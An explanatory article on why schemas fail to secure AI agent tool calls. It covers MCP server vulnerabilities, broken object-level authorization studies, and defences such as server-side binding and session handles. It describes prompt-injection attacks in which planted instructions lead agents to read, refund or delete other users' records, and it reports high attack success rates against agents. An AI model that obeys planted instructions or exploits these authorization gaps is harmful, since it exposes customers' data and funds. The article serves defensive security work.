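AWS's own PostgreSQL server instead compared the text with a list of forbidden inputs. In September 2026, AWS published two flaws in the server within a week. *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) describes the list as incomplete, so crafted SQL could change data that the tool should only have read. *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes a worse flaw, which let a query sent in the default read-only mode run operating-system commands on the database's host. It affected only databases that customers ran themselves and where the server's account had very high privileges.

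Version 1.1.7 fixes both flaws, but the bulletins recommend, as the strongest control, a database account with only the privileges the agent needs. If the account can only read two tables, a gap in the list matters much less, because PostgreSQL blocks everything else. Forkast, a news site, recommends a restricted account for similar reasons in its coverage of a gap in Postgres MCP Pro, another database server. It argues that developers are treating query parsers and read-only modes in the layer above the database as if they were the database's own security boundaries.

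Some checks are much weaker than AWS's list. Akamai, a cloud and security company, reviewed about 300 official tool servers and described flaws in three. The server for Apache Pinot, an analytics database, checked only that a query began with `SELECT`, so a caller could read any table.

The server for Apache Doris, another analytics database, validated the `query` argument but not `db_name`, which it placed in front of the query before sending both to the database. An attacker could therefore put SQL in the database name. Most database names consist of letters, digits and underscores, so a one-line `pattern` in the schema would have blocked the attack while rejecting few legitimate names.

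### A version-control tool and a file tool

Git is a program that tracks changes to the files in a folder, which is then called a repository. Anthropic's Git server has a setting that is supposed to confine an agent to one repository. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* reports that the server never compared this setting with the `repo_path` argument in a call, so the agent could work in any repository on the machine. It could also turn an ordinary folder into a repository and read the files in it.

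A second flaw involved a tool that compares two versions of the files. The server passed the tool's `target` argument, which was supposed to name a version, straight to Git's command line. Command-line programs usually treat a word that starts with a hyphen as an option, and one of Git's options writes the result of a comparison to a file. Passing that option as the `target` could therefore make the tool overwrite files.

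GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) describes a fix that rejects values starting with a hyphen and then uses Git to check that the value refers to a real version. A schema could do the first check with `"pattern": "^[^-]"`, which would block hardly any legitimate calls because Git doesn't let people create branches whose names start with a hyphen. The second check needs access to the repository, as does the fix for `repo_path` described in MITRE's *CVE-2025-68145*. In that fix, the server follows any symbolic links in the configured and requested paths, then checks that the requested path lies within the configured one.

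Anthropic initially classed Cyata's June 2025 report as merely informative. It reopened the case after Cyata showed that an attacker could run their own code by combining the Git server with a file-writing tool, and it released fixes in December. The combination worked because a repository's settings can contain commands, which Git runs when it processes certain files. A schema for either tool alone could not have ruled this out.

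The file tool in such a combination is often Anthropic's filesystem server, which confines an agent to folders that the operator lists. In *EscapeRoute*, Beber describes two ways to get out of those folders. The first worked because the server tested whether the requested path began with the same characters as an allowed folder's path. If the operator allowed `/shop/returns`, the agent could also open `/shop/returns_private`, a separate folder next to it.

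The other flaw was in how the server handled symbolic links. The server followed each link and raised an error if it led outside the allowed folders, but the surrounding code treated any error as a sign that the file didn't exist yet. It then checked only the folder containing the link, which was allowed, so the call went ahead. Together, the two flaws let an attacker read or write files anywhere the server's account had access. Anthropic released a fix on 1 July 2025.

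A `pattern` of `^/shop/returns/` could have stopped the first of these. Its final slash excludes the neighbouring folder, as long as another rule excludes `..`, which means "go up one folder" in a path. A pattern that restricts a tool to one website also needs the final slash, because without it the pattern admits longer host names that begin the same way. But no pattern can detect a symbolic link, because the path looks the same whether or not the file is a link.

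Developers keep making this mistake. Openwall's *Vulnerability report* (2026), posted in September, concerns a small independent server for text files that is also meant to keep agents inside certain folders. Its search tool checked for links leading outside only at the folder where the search started. It then followed any links further down and returned the contents of the linked files.

### Where a pattern is enough

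The most successful use of a schema among these cases comes from CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software automatically. One of its tools took a list of files, each with a `fileName`. The company Pluto Security found that the schema described this field as a file name but accepted any string. The server pasted the string into shell commands without quotation marks. Because characters such as semicolons have special meanings in a shell, a "file name" could contain commands, and CircleCI would run them in the customer's build system with access to that system's passwords and keys.

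CircleCI's fix, released in June 2026, added this line to the schema:

```json
"pattern": "^[A-Za-z0-9._-]+$"
```

Now a name can contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and hyphens. CircleCI also put quotation marks around the name in both commands, so that an attack would still fail if a bad value got past the schema.

This works because none of the permitted characters can end one shell command and start another, and few people need any others in a file name. People who use spaces or accented letters have to rename their files, which is a minor inconvenience. The same approach doesn't work for raw SQL, because the characters and words that make a query dangerous also appear in ordinary queries. A `pattern` can make a string safe if the legitimate values belong to a much simpler language than the one the interpreter accepts. The pattern also has to suit the interpreter. CircleCI's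 pattern allows a leading hyphen, so a developer who copied it for Git's `target` argument would reproduce the flaw in the Git server.

### Scanning arguments for dangerous text

Developers who can't avoid free-form strings may try to recognize the dangerous ones. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, present an open-source filter that intercepts tool calls before they run. It handles each call in three stages:

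1. It extracts every string from the arguments, including strings nested up to 32 levels deep. If there is too much to extract, it flags the call as suspicious.
2. It compares the strings with 22 patterns in seven categories, which include SQL injection, shell injection, attempts to leave a folder, and personal data.
3. It checks the arguments against policies written in JSON Schema.

The filter blocks calls that violate a policy, holds other high-risk calls for a person to review, and allows the rest. Because it sits between the model and the tools, developers can add it to an existing agent with two lines of code.

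In tests by Yuan and colleagues, it stopped all 48 attacks and 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false positive rate of 1.2%. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the second or more a language model typically takes to respond.

The speed result is convincing, but the perfect score on attacks shows only that the filter's patterns work on the sort of text they were written for. Yuan and colleagues assembled the 48 attacks from techniques that other researchers had already documented, and the patterns target the same well-known techniques. The test did not include an attacker who studied the filter and rewrote an attack until it got through. Yuan and colleagues note that the filter may miss new variants.

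Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of all attacks, the sample would be small. Let $p$ be the share of attacks that the filter misses. The chance of no misses in 48 independent attempts is $(1-p)^{48}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 0.06. So the result would be compatible with a filter that misses one attack in 17. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers also don't choose at random, but look for gaps like the one in AWS's list of forbidden inputs.

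The false positive rate depends heavily on the agent's work. All six false alarms were legitimate SQL queries with `OR` in their conditions, but the 500 calls also included file reads, web requests and text processing. If a quarter of the calls had been SQL queries, the rate among those would have been 4.8%. An agent that mostly writes complicated queries would probably trigger more false alarms than the overall rate suggests.

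A sample policy in *AEGIS* shows how hard it is to filter SQL with a pattern. To make a database tool read-only, it rejects any `query` that contains words like `INSERT`, `UPDATE` or `DELETE`. Because JSON Schema patterns are case-sensitive and SQL commands are not, this policy on its own would let the same commands through in lower case. It would also reject a harmless query that mentioned a column called `LAST_UPDATE`.

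The filter's biggest limitation with widening calls is that they often contain nothing suspicious. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, it rates a query for the names and email addresses of up to 50 customers in the United States as low risk and allows it. A marketing report may need exactly that data, but if the support agent sent the same query while dealing with a broken kettle, it would get the details of up to 50 unrelated customers.

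## Why do well-specified APIs still hand over other people's records?

Web developers faced harmless-looking requests for other people's records long before agents existed. An API is an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another, and an agent's tool often just passes the model's arguments to one. Developers can describe an API's operations and parameters in detail and still forget to check that a record belongs to the caller. Attackers have exploited that omission for years, so the history of API security shows what argument checks miss in practice.

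### The missing check and its neighbours

The swapped refund goes through because the check on the caller's right to that particular record is missing or faulty, a flaw called broken object-level authorization (BOLA). Attackers usually exploit it through insecure direct object reference (IDOR), supplying the identifier of someone else's record. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (Kaur, 2026) separates the terms because BOLA is broader. An attacker may not need to guess an identifier if another part of the API has leaked it.

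The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) introduced the term IDOR in 2007. In 2019 it published the API Security Top 10, a ranking of the main risks to APIs, with BOLA in first place. BOLA kept that place in the 2023 edition, which also lists two related failures:

| Failure | Rank in 2023 | What the server fails to check | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-level (BOLA) | 1 | Whether the caller may use this record | Customer C-311 reads C-402's order |
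| Property-level | 3 | Whether the caller may read or change this field | C-311 lowers the price on their own order |
| Function-level | 5 | Whether the caller may use this operation at all | C-311 runs an export meant for supervisors |

A list of permitted tools addresses the function-level failure. Broken object-level authorization (BOLA) is still possible because the customer is supposed to be able to look up orders, and the permitted lookup tool could also return another customer's order.

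### A valid request for a stranger's order

OpenAPI is a standard format for describing web APIs, and it uses schemas much like those for tools. The shop could publish this description of its order lookup:

```yaml
/orders/{order_id}:
  get:
    security:
      - customerLogin: []
    parameters:
      - name: order_id
        in: path
        required: true
        schema:
          type: string
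          pattern: "^ORD-[0-9]{5}$"
```

Customer C-311, who owns only ORD-10482, signs in and sends this request:

```http
GET /orders/ORD-10483
Authorization: Bearer token-for-C-311
```

The path exists, the login is genuine and the order number matches the pattern. If the server then runs the first query below, it returns C-402's order. The second query returns nothing, because it also compares the order's owner with the signed-in customer:

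```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = $1;
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = $1 AND customer = $2;
```

Both servers conform to the same published description. Barach (2026) notes in *AuthProbe* that an attacker's request can be identical, byte for byte, to a legitimate one. A firewall that searches requests for known attack patterns therefore cannot detect such a request.

The `security` line in the description requires a login but can't specify whose orders a customer may read. *OpenAPI Specification Extended Security Scheme* (Haddad, El Malki and Cozma, 2022) proposes an extension that lets developers mark which field identifies an object and which groups of users may create, read, update or delete it. A separate module records who created each object and compares that owner with the caller on later requests.

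The extension would make a forgotten check easier to notice. But the protection comes from the module's stored list of owners, which isn't in the description. Haddad and colleagues had not tested the scheme in a deployed API, and they warn that it might introduce new vulnerabilities.

### What 84 confirmed cases looked like

Kaur examined these failures in working products using the 200 most upvoted public HackerOne reports tagged "IDOR" or "Improper Access Control" from January 2021 to January 2026. On HackerOne, organizations invite researchers to report security flaws and sometimes publish the reports after fixing them.

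A first filter kept reports that named a specific object, gave evidence of access across a boundary between users, organizations or roles, and included some technical detail. Of the 122 reports that passed, Kaur fully classified 107 and confirmed 84 as BOLA. That is only 42% of the original 200, so the tags are a poor measure of how common BOLA is.

Kaur sorted the 84 cases into six families by the reason authorization failed:

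| Family | Cases | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Action-level | 35 (41.7%) | Changes, deletes or triggers something on another user's object |
| Direct reference | 31 (36.9%) | Reads another user's object by supplying an identifier that is known or easy to guess |
| Tenant isolation | 7 (8.3%) | Reaches the data of another organization on the same service |
| Workflow-context | 5 (6.0%) | Uses an object whose change of state should have ended access |
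| Chained disclosure | 4 (4.8%) | Collects an identifier from one operation and uses it in another |
| Object rebinding | 2 (2.4%) | Supplies a false value for a field that determines ownership |

In one action-level case, Mozilla's server let a signed-in user delete someone else's account by sending that person's email address. In a direct-reference case, the file-sharing product Nextcloud let users read a colleague's out-of-office details, including travel destination and phone number, by substituting a username.

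In 11.9% of cases, an ordinary user reached an object that belonged to someone with higher privileges, such as an administrator. These attackers were allowed to use the operation, so checking only their role would not have stopped them.

### Why the ranking reverses

Action-level cases lead in the raw count, but a few organizations supplied many of the reports. HackerOne, which accepts reports about its own platform, contributed 13 of the 84 cases, and the US Department of Defense contributed nine. Kaur recalculated the shares so that each organization's program counted equally:

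$$\text{share of family } f = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{n_{p,f}}{n_p}$$

Here $P$ is the number of programs, $n_p$ is the number of cases from program $p$, and $n_{p,f}$ is how many of those belong to family $f$. Each HackerOne case now counts for one thirteenth as much as a case from a program with only one. The share of action-level failures falls from 41.7% to 32.4% because they were unusually common among HackerOne's cases. Direct reference rises slightly, from 36.9% to 37.5%, and becomes the largest family.

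The weighted ranking isn't necessarily better. Seventeen programs contributed a single case each, so a fifth of the cases carry more than half the weight. The raw ranking is weak too, since the top category leads by only four cases and the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (31.7–52.4% for action-level and 27.4–47.6% for direct reference).

Kaur concludes that the two families are about equally common, but still calls action-level the largest in the paper's advice to testers. Under either ranking, a test that only tries to read another user's data will miss a large share of BOLA, because 46.4% of the cases across all six families involved modifying, deleting or triggering something.

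### Harder-to-guess identifiers help only a little

The identifiers were sequential numbers in 31 of the 84 cases, or 36.9%. An attacker who knows one such number can try others by adding or subtracting one. Another 20 cases involved usernames, email addresses, or random or encoded identifiers. Kaur could not determine the format in the remaining 33, so sequential numbers account for 61% of the cases with a known format.

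Some identifiers only look random. GraphQL, a query language for APIs, often uses global IDs that combine the service, the type of object and a number in one encoded string. One HackerOne ID, for example, decodes to `gid://hackerone/Report/3604288`. Anyone can decode the string, change the number and encode it again. Researchers used this method against HackerOne, GitLab and a Department of Defense system.

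Truly random identifiers prevent guessing, but they don't help once an attacker has seen one. In one case at the Department of Defense, a single crafted request returned the identifiers of 2,000 files belonging to other users. A second operation then returned the file for each identifier without checking who was asking.

Agents routinely read identifiers in search results, emails and notes. The seller's note in the kettle example contains the order number ORD-10483, so the attack would work just as well if the shop used long random strings as order numbers.

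### How far the percentages can be trusted

Kaur's sample includes only organizations that run a public program on HackerOne and choose to publish reports. Developer tools are therefore overrepresented, and only one case comes from financial services. Selecting the most upvoted reports may further skew the sample towards striking attacks or well-known companies. The percentages apply only to these reports and don't measure how common the flaw is in APIs generally.

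The classification is also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled in a fixed form for each report using Kaur's definitions, and people reviewed the cases marked as doubtful. Kaur coded 20 reports without seeing the model's answers and chose the same family as the model for 17 of them.

The three disagreements clustered around the boundary between direct-reference and action-level cases, which determines the ranking. Moving three cases from action-level to direct reference would reverse the raw order. Confidence is also low for 21 of the 84 cases because the reports implied access to another user's object without demonstrating it. These problems matter much less for the broad finding that the two families together make up most of the sample.

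### Which cases could a fixed schema have stopped?

In most of the six families, APIs hand over other people's records because, as shown earlier, a fixed schema can't tell one customer's valid identifier from another's. Direct reference and action-level attacks normally use such identifiers. Tenant isolation fails in the same way, but the identifier belongs to an organization instead of a person. In a workflow-context attack, the request may have been legitimate the day before. For example, Shopify let a shop's staff read a customer's personal information after the customer had been removed, which should have ended the staff's access.

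An argument schema also can't block the second step of a chained attack, because the stolen identifier is genuine. A response schema might block the first step by removing identifiers from responses, but only if no legitimate caller needs them.

Object rebinding is the only family of attacks that a fixed schema can often prevent entirely. The tight schema for `update_order` did this by rejecting the `customer` field, since customers have no reason to change who owns an order.

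This family has only two cases, and a schema alone might not have stopped both. In one, involving the Cosmos blockchain software, the code checked a sender's address supplied in the message instead of the authenticated caller, so an attacker could enter a victim's address and transfer the victim's funds. Removing the address field would have helped only if the developers had also changed where the code got the sender's address.

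The family totals don't give an exact count of preventable cases, because some attacks in other families also used arguments that the API may not have needed. In Mozilla's account deletion case, if users could delete only their own accounts, the server could have identified the account from the login instead of an email address. In the Frontegg case, an administrator changed an owner's API key through an undocumented method. A gateway that rejected every method missing from the published specification might have blocked that request. Even so, most of the 84 cases concern objects that some user had a legitimate reason to name.

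### Mass assignment: where rejecting extra fields works

A schema does much better against mass assignment, a property-level failure in which a server copies every field of a request into a stored record. The developer may have intended customers to change only a delivery note, but the code also accepts whatever else arrives:

```json
{
  "delivery_note": "Leave with neighbour",
  "price": 1,
  "fraud_score": 0
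}
```

An attacker can find undocumented field names such as `price` in the API's responses or guess them. The documentation doesn't list `price` as an input, but the server saves it if a request includes it. A validator can stop such a request because the forbidden field appears in the request itself. If the schema declares only `delivery_note` and sets `additionalProperties: false`, any other field makes the request fail validation.

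If a developer removes `customer` from the schema but forgets `additionalProperties: false`, the server may still accept that field and save a new owner, unless its code copies only named fields.

A fixed schema works well for limiting which fields an agent can edit, because those fields are often the same for every customer, but it does not control whose record the agent edits.

The property-level category also covers exposing fields the caller shouldn't see. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Broken Object Property Level Authorization?* explains that an API may grant access to a whole object without limiting which of its fields the caller can see. Even if the shop rejects extra arguments, its reply can still include a secret fraud score.

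### Finding missing checks from a specification

Attempts to detect broken object level authorization (BOLA) automatically show how much information a specification lacks. *Automatic detection of access control vulnerabilities via API specification processing* (Barabanov, Dergunov and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that reads only an OpenAPI file. The tool must first work out which parameters identify objects, since OpenAPI has no label for them. It looks for names ending in `ID`, descriptions containing words like "identifier", and paths in which a parameter follows a matching collection name, as in `/accounts/{account}`.

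Across seven test specifications, these rules found 80 of 94 identifiers and mislabelled three other parameters. The tool then suggested attacks for a tester to try. In the largest specification, it flagged 178 of 182 endpoints, the addresses where the API accepts requests.

Such a long list is to be expected because almost any operation that takes an identifier needs an authorization check. The specification shows where the check belongs but not whether the code performs it, so Barabanov and colleagues describe the results as potential vulnerabilities.

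Barach's AuthProbe adds live tests to the specification. It needs at least two accounts, because with one account it can't tell whether a returned record belongs to somebody else. For accounts belonging to Alice and Bob, the main test works like this:

1. The tool finds pairs of operations in the specification, one that lists objects and one that fetches a single object.
2. It calls the list operation from each account and treats the results as the objects that account may read.
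3. It requests Alice's objects while signed in as Bob, and the reverse.
4. It reports a leak if the request succeeds and the returned object has the requested identifier.

Barach tested the tool on two small recruitment APIs, one deliberately vulnerable and one corrected. Each account had three job applications, and the tool found all six possible reads across accounts in the vulnerable API. It found no problems in the corrected one, although both APIs had the same specification.

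The test shows that the method works on the flaw it was designed to find, but Barach wrote both APIs. AuthProbe also tests only reading, so it would miss the attacks that modify or delete objects. It relies on the list operation to establish ownership. If that operation mistakenly returned every order to every customer, AuthProbe would treat all of them as entitled to every order and report no leak.

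### Inferring the rules from code and traffic

Source code provides more evidence. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Broken Object-Level Authorization Vulnerabilities in Database-Backed Applications*, first studied 101 known BOLA flaws in open-source software. Every one came from a missing or incomplete check:

- 63 lacked a check that the user owned the object.
- 22 lacked a check on an object's status, such as whether a discussion was still open for comments.
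- 9 lacked a check on a parent object, such as the forum that contained a notice.
- 7 lacked a check that the user belonged to the right group.

Their tool, BolaRay, infers which of these checks an operation needs from links between database tables. In the shop, a `customer` column in the orders table would suggest that each order belongs to one customer. Developers often don't declare such links in the database, so BolaRay also works them out from the program's queries. In 25 applications, it found 193 real vulnerabilities and raised 54 false alarms.

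A link between tables doesn't always reveal the right access rule. *Rethinking Broken Object Level Authorization Attacks Under Zero Trust Principle* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a website where only an article's author may edit it but any reader may "like" it. Both actions update the article's record, so a tool that allows only the owner to update an article would wrongly treat the "like" button as a vulnerability.

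BolaZ, a research tool, follows identifiers through an application. If the order history page gets its order numbers from a query limited to the signed-in customer, BolaZ infers that the operation for opening an order should accept only those numbers. It reported 36 vulnerabilities in ten open-source projects, and the researchers who built it confirmed 35 of them by hand.

This approach assumes that an application offers users only the identifiers they may use. Some applications instead send everything to the browser and hide the buttons that a user shouldn't press. BolaZ missed some connections in one such project because it couldn't interpret the condition for showing a button.

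An outside monitor has even less information. The one in Lin, Cheng and Mao (2026), *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization*, has access only to requests and responses. It can't treat a successful response as proof of permission, because a server with broken object-level authorization also responds successfully to attackers. The monitor therefore checks for several independent pieces of evidence before treating a user as authorized to act on an object.

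On 64,400 synthetic requests, the monitor caught every attack but also flagged 33.65% of the legitimate requests. Lin and colleagues report an F1 score of 56.63%, which combines recall (the share of attacks caught) with precision (the share of alarms that were correct). Since recall was 100%, precision must be $0.5663/(2-0.5663)$, or about 39%, so roughly six in ten alarms were false. That would be far too many for a shop to block calls automatically, whereas the shop's own server can determine whether a call is legitimate by looking up the order's owner.

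### McHire: a chatbot company with an ordinary API flaw

A flaw in an AI product may not involve the AI. Most McDonald's franchisees use the recruitment service McHire, where applicants chat with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai. Security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry describe in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (ian.sh) how they gained access to McHire's data.

They began by applying for a job and trying prompt injection on Olivia. This failed, apparently because the bot could give only preset responses. They then found a login page for Paradox.ai staff and entered `123456` as both username and password. This made them administrators of a test restaurant, where they could see how the service handled applications.

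The restaurant's page fetched each applicant's details through an internal API, using a number called `lead_id`. The testers' own application had a `lead_id` of about 64,185,742. When they lowered the number, the API returned the details of a real person who had applied to another restaurant. The data included names, addresses, phone numbers and a token for logging in as the applicant.

The weak password let the researchers in, and the missing object-level check let them read the records of other restaurants' applicants. The exposure did not involve the model. A schema could have required `lead_id` to be a positive whole number, but every number the researchers tried would have passed. Barach later modelled AuthProbe's vulnerable test API on this flaw.

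Carroll and Curry said an attacker could have reached the records of more than 64 million applicants. McDonald's said the researchers viewed only five records, according to Communications of the ACM. Carroll and Curry reported the flaw on 30 June 2025. The password stopped working within two hours, and Paradox.ai confirmed the next day that it had resolved both issues.

### Grackle: the same missing check in an agent's tools

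Grackle is software that lets agents work on tasks in separate workspaces and call tools through the Model Context Protocol. Each agent can have a token that is supposed to confine it to its own part of the system.

In March 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-647h-p824-99w7* (2026) described a flaw in two tools for searching and reading stored knowledge. An agent in one workspace could enter another workspace's identifier as `workspaceId` and read that workspace's data. The developers had given restricted agents the tools without passing the tools' code any information about the caller. A stricter format for `workspaceId` would not have prevented this, because the other workspace's identifier was valid. According to Snyk's *Improper Restriction of Communication Channel to Intended Endpoints Affecting @grackle-ai/mcp package* (2026), version 0.70.2 fixed the flaw.

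GitLab's *GHSA-f9ff-5x35-7gfw* (2026) describes a broader problem, which came to light in July and affects all versions up to 0.132.1. Some tools that make changes checked whether the calling agent had authority over the task or session named in the arguments, but several others did not. OffSeq's *GHSA-f9ff-5x35-7gfw* lists five: `task_update`, `task_delete`, `task_resume`, `session_kill` and `session_resume`. An agent acting on a planted instruction could, for instance, delete another agent's task by supplying its identifier.

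The backend, which carried out the changes, didn't catch these calls either. The tool server connected to it with a key that had full access, and the backend made no checks based on which agent had started the call. Any tool without its own check therefore accepted other agents' identifiers. A support agent that reaches the order database through a single account has the same weakness.

The recommended repair is to add the missing checks immediately, then move the rule into the central code that receives every tool call. That code should reject any call that names a task or session the caller has no authority over, so that a new tool is protected even if its developer forgets to add a check. As of 12 July 2026, GitLab's database still listed no fixed version.

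## Can the dangerous argument be taken out of the model's hands?

Grackle's developers had to remember to add an ownership check to every tool that accepted an identifier, and they missed at least five. A tool that doesn't accept an identifier doesn't need that check. A developer can often redesign a tool so that the model never supplies the risky value, or can only pick it from a short list.

Relying on the model to choose well is a poor alternative. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 100 ordinary requests, each with five planted attacks. On average, 90.55% of attacks succeeded against agents that decided one step at a time and 79.05% against agents that planned first. The more capable models tended to do worse, apparently because they follow complex instructions better.

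*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports the opposite pattern. Across 27 models, the cheaper ones attempted an unauthorized call in 60.3% of trials on average, and flagship models in 18.9%. The two tests used different attacks, so their results don't show which group is safer, but even 18.9% is far too high for a tool that pays out money.

### Let the server fill in the customer

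The customer number is the easiest argument to remove. Once C-311 has signed in, the shop's server already knows who the customer is. Server-side binding means filling an argument from the authenticated session, so that the model never supplies it. The developer deletes `customer` from the schema of `search_orders` and adds it in code:

```python
def search_orders(last_days, session):
    return db.query(
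        """SELECT id, status, total FROM orders
           WHERE customer = $1
             AND placed_on >= CURRENT_DATE - $2::int
           LIMIT 50""",
        session.customer_id, last_days)
```

The model now supplies only `last_days`. A planted instruction can't redirect the search to C-402, because the call has no field for a customer. If the same software serves several shops, the server can bind the shop's identifier too, which keeps one shop's agent out of another's data.

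Binding also avoids the conflict between safety and usefulness in fixed schemas. With the field removed, everyone is allowed to call `search_orders(90)`, and each customer gets their own orders.

Several frameworks support this design. LangChain, a framework for building agents, lets developers mark an argument as injected. According to LangChain's *InjectedToolArg*, the schema sent to the model omits such arguments, and the framework fills them in when the tool runs. LangChain's *How to pass run time values to tools* warns that letting a model control the user ID may be a security risk. Google's *MCP Toolbox for Databases tool for ADK* describes a similar setting, `bound_params`, that fixes values such as a region and hides them from the model. The Toolbox can also take a value directly from the user's login token, which LlamaIndex's *MCP Toolbox For Databases* lists as "Authenticated Parameters".

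Developers have to choose to use these features, and some runtimes don't support them. In the forum thread *How to use InjectedToolArg in AgentExecutor*, a developer asked why LangChain's validation schema still included the marked arguments. A reply explained that the AgentExecutor runtime doesn't inject them. The server also has to overwrite or reject any value it receives for a hidden field, because a caller might send one anyway.

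### The Agno flaw

Agno is a framework for building agents, and its AgentOS component makes them available over a network. A signed-in user's requests carry a login token with a "subject" field that names the user. The token has a digital signature, so changing the name invalidates the token.

In May 2026, Aikido's *agno is vulnerable to Insecure Direct Object Reference (IDOR)* (2026) described several AgentOS routes that trusted a different field. They required a login but then took `user_id` from the request. Alice could send her own valid token along with Bob's `user_id` and gain access to his traces, approvals and workflows. In simplified form, the repair looks like this:

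```python
user_id = request["user_id"]   # before: whatever the caller sent
user_id = token["sub"]         # after: the user who signed in
```

Version 2.6.6 overwrites any supplied `user_id` before the request reaches the database or a workflow. This lets older programs that still send the field keep working, although rejecting a mismatch would make attempted attacks easier to notice.

Eleven days earlier, Aikido's *agno is vulnerable to Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key* (2026) had described a similar flaw in how AgentOS handled tool calls under the Model Context Protocol. Version 2.6.5 fixed it by taking the user from the verified token before any tool's code ran. But the fix did not cover the other routes, so developers who upgraded after the first advisory were still exposed to the flaw there.

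The protection also depends on whose identity is in the token. According to Agno's documentation, the `user_isolation` setting confines ordinary users to their own sessions but lets administrators bypass the limit. If the shop ran its support agent with an administrator's token, the setting would not confine the agent.

A flaw in Aegra, another agent server, allows a rough comparison between keeping an identifier argument and removing it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38409* lists three vulnerable operations that all accepted a conversation's `thread_id` from the caller. Three related operations were safe because the server created a new `thread_id` each time instead of accepting one. But the safe operations can't continue an existing conversation, so a developer can't always remove the argument.

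Later code can also undo a binding. 0xn3va's *Executing AI agent on behalf another user in LangSmith Agent Builder* describes a flaw, since resolved, in a product for building agents. The server put the user's identity into the settings for each run. An attacker could add a setting with the same name plus an invisible null character. When the software stripped that character, the attacker's value replaced the server's. The attack combined four weaknesses, including the lack of a strict schema that would have rejected the extra field.

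### Give each mode its own tool

A login doesn't determine whether an update should be a preview or a real change, so the server can't use it to fill in `mode`. Instead, the developer can replace `update_order` with `preview_order_update`, `apply_order_update` and `force_order_update`. Each takes an order and its new details, and the code behind each tool sets the mode. The customers' agent gets the preview and apply tools, and only the supervisors' agent gets `force_order_update`.

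Separate tools make better use of the controls that frameworks already have than an `enum` would, though an `enum` could also keep `force` away from customers. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All of them let developers restrict which tools an agent could call, but none checked by default whether the user was authorized to use particular argument values. Once `force` is a separate tool, the developer can withhold it with an ordinary tool list.

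Splitting a tool into a separate tool for each value of an argument makes the list of tools longer, which gives the model more chances to pick the wrong one. Splitting by several arguments multiplies the number of tools, so three modes and four kinds of order would produce 12. The design suits arguments with few possible values that differ greatly in how much power they give the model.

Splitting the tool achieves little if the agent can still call the more powerful version. Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model that might have retried with `force` could just as easily retry with `force_order_update`.

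### The confused deputy

The model still has to choose an order, since many customers have several. The agent's database account can refund any order, including ORD-10483, which belongs to someone else. Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, after a story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

The story concerns a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, SYSX, because it recorded statistics in a file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

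The compiler used two authorities, its own for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output, but it had no way to indicate which one applied to a request. Banning output to SYSX would have blocked legitimate requests. The engineers added a way to switch between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

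*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a definition that applies to agents. Let $R$ be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a target for a user and

$$(\text{user}, \text{target}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (\text{agent}, \text{target}) \in R.$$

In the shop, the user is C-311 and the target is ORD-10483.

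Hardy's remedy was a capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of the file's name. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not give one to the compiler. Miller, Yee and Shapiro call this principle "No Designation Without Authority" in *Capability Myths Demolished*.

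A plain order number breaks the principle because it names an order without carrying any authority over it. Anyone can write ORD-10483 in a note. If the model copies that number into a refund call, the server combines the name from the note with the authority of the agent's account. Miller and colleagues argue that when names and authority are passed separately, recombining them is likely to produce confused deputies.

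Unix has a partial remedy that also suits agents. In the version in UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file. The compiler can't obtain another file by guessing a number, because its descriptors refer only to files it has opened or received.

### Lists and handles for one session

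The shop can restrict an agent to the customer's own orders in two ways. One is to look up those orders when the session starts and reject any other order number. The other is to give the agent handles, which are labels that work only within one session:

| Session | Handle | Order |
|---|---|---|
| C-311 | `order_1` | ORD-10482 |
| C-402 | `order_1` | ORD-10483 |

The server adds an order to the table only after checking its owner. `search_orders` returns the handle alongside the order's details, and `refund_order` accepts only a handle, which the server looks up:

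```python
order_id = session.handles[handle]   # fails if the handle isn't in this session
```

If the model copies ORD-10483 from a seller's note, the lookup fails. If the note contains `order_1` instead, the handle still refers to C-311's own order. The search results can also show the real order number so that the agent can discuss it with the customer.

Both designs permit the same orders, but they fail differently when a developer makes a mistake. If a new tool omits the list check, it will accept ORD-10483 again. A tool that omits the handle lookup will search the database for an order called `order_1` and find nothing. The developer will probably notice the broken tool during testing, whereas a missing list check causes no trouble until somebody exploits it.

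Mellafe Zuvic tested an allowlist in ScopeGate, a program that checks each call before it runs. In one demonstration, LangChain's default code changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. ScopeGate blocked the same call because the attacker's account wasn't on its list. It also stopped 48 hand-written attacks, which used tricks such as invisible characters and unusual number formats. A model that was told why each attempt was refused made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate stopped them all. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the test.

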